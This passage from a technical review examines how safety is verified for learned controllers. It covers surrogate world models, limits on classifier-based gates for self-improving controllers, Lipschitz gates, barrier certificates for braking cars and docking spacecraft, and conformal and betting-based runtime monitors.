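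These guarantees hold only for the surrogate. The world model was trained on frames from a driving simulator, and no theorem relates its images to those of a real camera. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, it scored 0.82 on new colour frames, compared with 0.49 for the GAN. But the proof still doesn't cover effects that the model never learned to generate, such as dirt on the lens. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for vision-based controllers has the same limitation, because it also depends on an image generator.

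Verification also affected the choice of network. For the colour test, the team replaced the benchmark's distance-reading network with a simpler one, whose average error was 0.38 metres. A network of the original design and size had an error of 0.17 metres, but the program could prove 10 cells safe with it in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the simpler network.

A safety classifier can use any surrogate that runs, even one too large to verify, so it avoids this compromise. But its labels are only as accurate as the images the surrogate generates. Adding the lighting and weather settings to the classifier's inputs lets it learn that a starting state is safe by day and unsafe at dusk, provided the surrogate renders dusk accurately.

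### Retraining the policy

Retraining changes π, so every stored label describes the old closed loop. Many labels may still be right. If the car's new policy brakes at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, its stopping distance grows by at most 1.8 metres, so only the labels of safe starts within 1.8 metres of the boundary can change. But for a neural network, no single number like the braking rate describes the effect of retraining.

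Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that classifiers are the wrong tool for controllers that keep changing. His classifiers judge versions of a controller, each given by its list of weights, and not initial conditions. A program proposes one new version after another, and a gate accepts or rejects each. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th version if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the version if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

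- Σ δₙ is finite, which keeps the total risk bounded.
- Σ TPRₙ is infinite, so that the controller never stops improving.

He proves that TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙᵝ, where β is less than 1 and both constants depend on how much the safe and unsafe versions overlap. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 3/4, TPRₙ is at most C/n^1.5. These terms sum to at most about 2.6C, so the second condition, which requires an infinite sum, fails. The theorem covers every schedule in which δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), can satisfy both conditions.

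### Eighteen failed classifiers

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested the claim on a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. Random changes to a safe version of the network left it safe about 19% of the time. Scrivens tested three gates designed for the task on 500 proposed changes. A fixed network accepted 37% of unsafe versions and 42% of safe ones. A regularly retrained network eventually rejected everything. A gate built around a barrier function accepted 9% of unsafe versions and only 5% of safe ones.

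Another fifteen configurations, each trained on 1,000 labelled versions, included support vector machines, random forests and deep networks. All eighteen failed the two conditions. One deep network classified its training data perfectly, but on new versions its false acceptances totalled 52 and its correct acceptances 66, so it did little better than chance.

Five types of classifier also failed on each of three simulated robots in MuJoCo, whose controllers had 496 to 1,824 weights. For the largest controller, which ran a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, all five accepted unsafe versions at a higher rate than safe ones. A version counted as safe if its average reward was above a threshold, so the tests measured performance more than physical safety.

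The count of eighteen is less informative than it looks, because a classifier with a constant error rate always fails the first condition. Even one error in a billion adds up to infinity over endless versions. The classifiers' weak separation of safe from unsafe versions is more informative. In the MuJoCo tests, the averages of the two groups differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. If both groups follow normal distributions that far apart, the best possible gate that admits 0.1% of unsafe versions admits only about 0.13% of safe ones.

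### The Lipschitz alternative

Scrivens proposes a gate that uses a proof. It starts from a version θ₀ that is safe on a fixed list of scenarios, where the robot always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. A Lipschitz constant L limits how far any trajectory can move when the weights change by one unit. The gate accepts a new version θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

No trajectory can then move by as much as m, so none reaches an obstacle. For the 240-weight controller, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, which gives a ball of radius 0.0073. All 200 random versions tested inside it were safe. To go beyond this ball, the program moves to the best version found, checks it again, and draws a new ball around it.

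In its main test, the gate accepted all 500 changes without an error. But all 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted every change would have had the same record. The changes were also about thirty times smaller than those given to the classifiers. With changes of the original size, the ball would accept fewer than one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on the value of L. Scrivens mostly estimated L from sampled changes and multiplied the largest result by 2.5. In one of five repetitions of a test with a robot arm and obstacles, six of 400 checks accepted unsafe versions. A correct L would have prevented this. For controllers with up to 17,408 weights, he also derived L mathematically, which makes the guarantee sound but the ball much smaller.

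The argument against classifiers relies on a theorem which assumes that any group of versions with a positive share of the safe ones also includes a positive share of the unsafe ones. The ball contains safe versions and no unsafe ones, so the assumption is false for a classifier that takes all the weights as input. It can hold for a classifier that takes only a summary, such as the 13 features used in some of the tests. The failures on the full weights therefore suggest that learning a boundary in 240 dimensions takes more than 1,000 examples, not that it is impossible.

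The assumption usually fails for initial conditions too. In a deterministic closed loop, each start is either safe or unsafe, and Phan and colleagues' classifiers separated the two with more than 99% accuracy. Scrivens lists perfectly separable groups as a case outside his theorem. The groups overlap again when the inputs omit a variable that affects safety, such as the varying braking rate. A classifier that uses only distance and speed then can't be right every time, and reducing its false-safe errors means rejecting more safe starts.

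Risk does accumulate across initial conditions. If each accepted start has a 0.1% chance of failure, 1,000 independent starts have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 starts requires a failure probability of about one in a million per start. Showing that with 95% confidence takes three million runs without a failure. The number of runs needed is large but finite, because a real controller makes a finite number of starts.

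The Lipschitz bound could also save work after retraining. Scrivens's gate covers only the scenarios it tests, 100 pairs of starting points and targets in the main test, so an operator can't use it to determine which other starts are safe. But if L holds over the whole region of starts, every safe run whose margin exceeds L times the change in the weights keeps its label, and the engineer needs to simulate only the remaining starts again. With L at 44.6, a change of 0.001 in the weights preserves every safe label with a margin above 0.045, but a change of 0.1 would require a margin of 4.5 in a workspace only 20 units wide.

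## Can the classifier be made into a proof or a runtime monitor?

Suppose a safety classifier for the braking car has its boundary at d = v²/11. It labels a start 85 metres from the obstacle at 30 m/s as safe, but the car crashes about 4.6 seconds later. The error can be seen well before the crash. Let B = v²/11 − d, so the classifier labels a state safe when B is negative. B is −3.2 at the start, −0.7 after one second and +1.4 after two. The label has switched from safe to unsafe, although the car has only braked as it always does.

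An engineer can look for such switches in advance by having a solver search all possible states, which can lead to a proof. The engineer can also look for them during a run by having a program recompute B at every step, which turns the classifier into a monitor.

### The condition that a classifier lacks

A barrier certificate also separates states by the sign of a function, but no step of the closed loop may lead from a negative value to a non-negative one. The function B = v²/11 − d fails this condition. While the car brakes, v²/11 falls by 10v/11 per second and d falls by v, so B rises by v/11 per second, and trajectories that start just inside the accepted region leave it. With the boundary at d = v²/9, B becomes v²/9 − d and falls by v/9 per second, so no trajectory can leave. That cautious classifier is therefore a valid certificate, and it covers 67% of the rectangle.

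A classifier can fail this step condition and still classify every starting state correctly. The line d = 3v, for example, has no false-safe errors but isn't a barrier certificate. Engineers who want a certificate therefore usually build the step condition into training.

### Train, search, retrain

The usual procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample states and compute where the closed loop goes from each of them in one step.
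2. Train a network B on these samples, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the certificate's conditions.
3. Ask a solver for any state, sampled or not, at which a condition fails.
4. If the solver finds one, add it and some nearby states to the data and return to step 2.
5. If the solver proves that no such state exists, B is a certificate.

Suppose the candidates for the car have the form c·v² − d. For c = 1/11, the solver might return the state with 57.5 metres left at 25 m/s. B is negative there but becomes positive one second later. Retraining on this state raises c. The solver can keep finding violations until c reaches 1/10, which gives the true boundary.

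Phan and colleagues used a similar loop to remove false-safe errors from their classifiers, but their genetic algorithm could miss some. A solver that covers every state would find any that remain, but it needs equations for the plant and has to check the policy and the certificate together, so both networks must be small. The loop may also never finish.

### A spacecraft that docks

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to a simulated 12 kg spacecraft that moves in a plane and docks with another. The moving spacecraft's state is two positions and two velocities. It must reach a square 0.7 metres wide and stay below a speed limit, which is about 0.2 m/s near the target and rises slowly with distance.

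Ordinary reinforcement learning was unreliable on this task. The team trained networks of seven sizes and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Six of the seven docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of runs that kept to the speed limit varied between 5% and 100%, with no consistent relation to network size.

Their certificate V has to prove both that the spacecraft stays safe and that it arrives:

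- V(x) ≤ β at every allowed start;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β;
- from any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε at every step, so it never climbs to α. If V also has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal. The proof gives only a weak limit on how long this takes. The team set β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth, so if the lowest value of V were −10, the spacecraft could take up to 110 million steps. In simulation, the spacecraft docked in 50 to 60 steps with the larger networks.

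The policy had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30. A basic version of the loop succeeded once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V inside the goal and the unsafe region in advance, which left less to learn in training. With this change, the loop succeeded for starts up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, though in only two of five attempts at that limit.

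They got further by splitting the task into stages. The first policy brings the spacecraft to the dock from nearby, and each later policy only has to bring it into a region already certified for an earlier policy. Five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away along each axis. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

The loop retrains the policy along with the certificate, so the proof applies to five new policies and a rule for switching between them. An engineer who must verify an existing policy can keep it fixed and retrain only the certificate. The loop then fails if the policy is unsafe, and it may also fail on a safe policy if the certificate network is too simple.

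Other methods did worse on the same task. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports that forward, backward and grid-based reachability all failed. With the grid-based method, they kept finding cycles of cells, so they couldn't rule out a spacecraft that circles forever. They did prove that within 12 steps either the distance to the target or the speed falls, but that isn't enough to prove docking. Even this result required a smaller network and a new reward, because the original policy sometimes flew away from the target for many steps before turning back.

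### Certificates without a known model

The spacecraft's equations of motion are standard, but for many systems nobody has equations that a solver can use. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover such equations from data. They assume that each state variable's next value is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. Their main example has six terms, so seven consecutive states from a single run give six equations for the six weights. The solver can then check a certificate against the recovered model.

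The certificate B may also rise temporarily, by up to ε in one step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was before them. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, B must also be at most 0 at every start and above 0.1 at every unsafe state. For the braking car, the function 3v − d does not qualify, because it rises too far. When the car brakes from 30 m/s at 91 metres from the obstacle, the function rises from −1 to 21.5 and returns to −1 when the car stops. A certificate could allow that rise only if every unsafe state had a value above 21.5, but a car touching the obstacle at 5 m/s has a value of 15.

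The main example has two state variables and no neural-network policy. The solver rejected the first candidate, the team added 20 points near the counterexample, and the second candidate passed. The same function failed the ordinary condition, which does not allow the function's value to rise. The proof depends on noise-free measurements and a complete list of terms. Contact between a robot's foot and the ground would be hard to express this way. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that the method still scales poorly.

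Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a barrier that starts out as a classifier. During training, they label visited states safe or unsafe and fit a sum of Gaussian kernels to the labels, much like the support vector machine of Quindlen and colleagues. From the recorded transitions they then estimate c, a limit on how much B can rise per step on average. If B is at most η at the start and at least ν at every unsafe state, then over T steps

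P(unsafe) ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

The bound is useful over long horizons only if c is very small. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 15% when c = 0.0001 but exceeds 100% when c = 0.001.

This method handles much larger systems. Over seven simulated tasks, the guaranteed probability of safety ranged from 57.2% for a car on a hill (two state variables) to 97.2% for a pole on a cart. For a humanoid with 376 state variables, it was 87.2%. That guarantee permits a fall in about one run in eight, although the humanoid had no violations in the test runs.

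The bound assumes independent samples and dynamics from a known family of functions. Majumdar and colleagues sample at random from stored transitions, but many of those transitions come from the same runs. Their check requires only that some action at each state keeps the rise within c, so the bound holds for the policy only if the policy chooses such actions.

### One barrier for many obstacles

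A certificate normally covers one arrangement of obstacles. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, train a barrier on the vehicle's position and motion relative to a single obstacle, then apply it separately to each obstacle on a new map. They use known equations of motion, so only the map is new. As with a classifier, the training labels come from simulation, and a state is labeled unsafe if the vehicle would enter the obstacle's safety margin even while braking.

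The transfer works only if the relative coordinates contain everything that determines how they will change. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can use its engine. A barrier that omits the direction of approach treats both cases the same. In a test of approaches from below, braking could have prevented a collision from 65 of the starting states. The aircraft still collided from 16 of them with this barrier, and from 5 with a barrier that included the direction.

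Bhave and Khound verified small, randomly drawn boxes of states. The barrier condition held throughout 99.62% of the boxes for a simple point mass and 97.20% for the aircraft. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they tested only individual states, and the condition held at more than 99% of them. These figures estimate how often the condition holds, whereas a proof would need it to hold everywhere, so the barrier still has an error rate, as a classifier does.

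### From a start to the current state

An engineer can use the classifier as a runtime monitor by feeding it the current state as if it were an initial state. Each prediction then covers the T seconds after that state. A small network can run between control steps, while a detailed simulation is often too slow.

Small error rates matter more when the classifier runs repeatedly. A monitor that checks the state 20 times a second makes 1,200 predictions a minute. If 0.1% of them are false alarms, the operator gets 1.2 false alarms a minute on average.

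Real sensors also don't measure the whole state. A single radar reading gives the car's distance from the obstacle but not its speed, which takes at least two readings. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, give their monitor a sequence of noisy measurements. They compare a network that predicts safety directly from the measurements with a pair of networks, one to estimate the states and one to classify them. They train the pair together at the end so that the classifier adjusts to the estimator's errors. The pair tended to do better, and accuracy exceeded 99% on most of the six test systems.

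The monitor can also reject predictions that are too uncertain to trust. Conformal prediction tests each label, "safe" and "unsafe", by comparing how badly it fits the network's output with how badly the true labels fitted in the calibration data. If neither label fits much worse than usual, the prediction is uncertain. Cairoli and colleagues use these measures of uncertainty in a rule for accepting or rejecting predictions, chosen to make as few wrong decisions as possible. The rule caught nearly all prediction errors on most of the systems. They then retrain the monitor on inputs similar to those that gave uncertain predictions.

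The formal guarantee is narrower. For a chosen error level ε, the set of labels that pass the test contains the true label with probability 1 − ε, provided that the new measurements are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive measurements in one run overlap, which breaks this assumption. In tests, the sets were still about as reliable as promised on such data, but the guarantee does not cover this case. The probability also applies to each prediction separately, not to all the predictions in a run together.

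### Adjusting the margin during a run

Adaptive conformal inference drops standard conformal prediction's assumption that the order of the data doesn't matter, and adjusts as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it to decide when a learned "safe" policy should take over from the policy that performs the task. A learned function Q estimates how safe the system will be if it takes a given action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter allows the task policy's action only if its Q value exceeds a threshold plus a margin.

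The margin comes from past errors. After each step, the filter uses the new observation to compute how much Q overestimated safety. A miss is an overestimate larger than the margin. The filter sets the margin so that a share αₜ of past overestimates exceeds it, and updates this share by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the miss rate that the engineer will accept, and λ is the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in ten is a miss.

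If αₜ drops to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, three misses in a row are enough to trigger this. So T steps contain fewer than 0.1T + 3 misses, whatever the system does, which means at most 102 misses in 1,000 steps and six in 40.

A long-run average still doesn't guarantee that a single run is safe. At 20 decisions a second, 40 steps take two seconds, and a car could pass the last point where it could have stopped during one of those six misses. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft, and it applies to the learned estimate of safety, not actual safety. If the network gives the same estimates for an icy road as for a dry one at every step, those estimates may agree with one another while the car slides towards the obstacle.

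In two simulated driving tasks with camera images, the adaptive filter had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially under conditions the training data did not cover.

### Watching the certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks during a run whether a learned barrier's step condition still holds. The barrier B, built for systems with random disturbances, is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The step condition is that B's expected value does not rise from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of B at the start.

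A single run doesn't reveal an expected value, so the monitor accumulates evidence by betting that B will rise. It starts with capital M = 1 and after each step multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet. The bet depends only on earlier changes and grows when B has been rising. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy increases M on average, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, an alarm set to sound at M = 20 would then sound in at most 5% of runs, however long they last.

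This limits false alarms, but the monitor can still miss real dangers. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 1 as the system becomes unsafe. M can't go below zero, so the bets must stay small enough that M grows at most tenfold, and it never reaches the alarm threshold of 20. This isn't a statistical error, because a certificate that starts at 0.1 allows a 10% chance of failure, so one failed run isn't enough to reject it at the 5% level.

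An alarm doesn't imply danger either. In one test, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. In a second test, where the certificate was invalid from the start, stopping each run at the alarm reduced the share of runs that became unsafe from 42.9% to 22.7%.

They also simulated a robot arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating every movement command by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and locked the arm's brakes when the alarm went off. The table gives the results of 180 faulty runs with α = 10% and different alarm thresholds.

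| Threshold during the run | Limit on false alarms | Runs that left the safe workspace |
|---|---|---|
| no stop | none | 46.1% |
| low at first, then rising | 27% | 10.6% |
| constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| high at first, then falling | 10% | 36.1% |

The failure rate was lowest with the weakest limit on false alarms. Even with that limit, some runs left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping also didn't raise the task completion rate, which was 5.6% in the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it.

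### A fallback that still works

A warning prevents an accident only if some other action is still safe. Cairoli and colleagues mention the Simplex architecture, in which a failsafe mode takes over when a monitor predicts trouble. Locking the brakes is often good enough for a robot arm, but a quadrotor can't just stop its motors, because it would fall.

The switch must also come early enough. Suppose a policy lets the car coast towards the obstacle at 30 m/s, and a monitor predicts collisions two seconds ahead. The warning comes at 60 metres, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. A three-second horizon would give the warning at exactly 90 metres, leaving no time to react.

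Predicting whether the fallback could still save the car is therefore more useful than predicting whether the policy will fail. The braking rule has a known certificate, B = v²/10 − d. A program could allow any action the network chooses that keeps B negative after the next step, and brake otherwise. If B starts negative and the model is accurate, the network cannot cause a crash. The proof covers only the braking rule, so it doesn't require verifying the network.

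Most systems have no such formula, so engineers have to learn which states the fallback works from. They can train a safety classifier on runs of the fallback, but when it wrongly labels a state safe, the monitor switches to the fallback late. The fallback itself may also lack a proof. Huriot and colleagues, for example, hand control to the safest policy they could learn, which they don't certify.

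In Bhave and Khound's quadrotor experiments, adding a fallback reduced collisions. At each step, their program changes the requested action as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition, simulates the result, and brakes if no action passes this check. Neither the check nor the braking has a proof. With both, none of 576 runs from rest ended in a collision, compared with five using the barrier alone. When the quadrotor started close to an obstacle and moving towards it, more than 180 of 288 runs ended in a collision, all from states in which braking could no longer prevent one.
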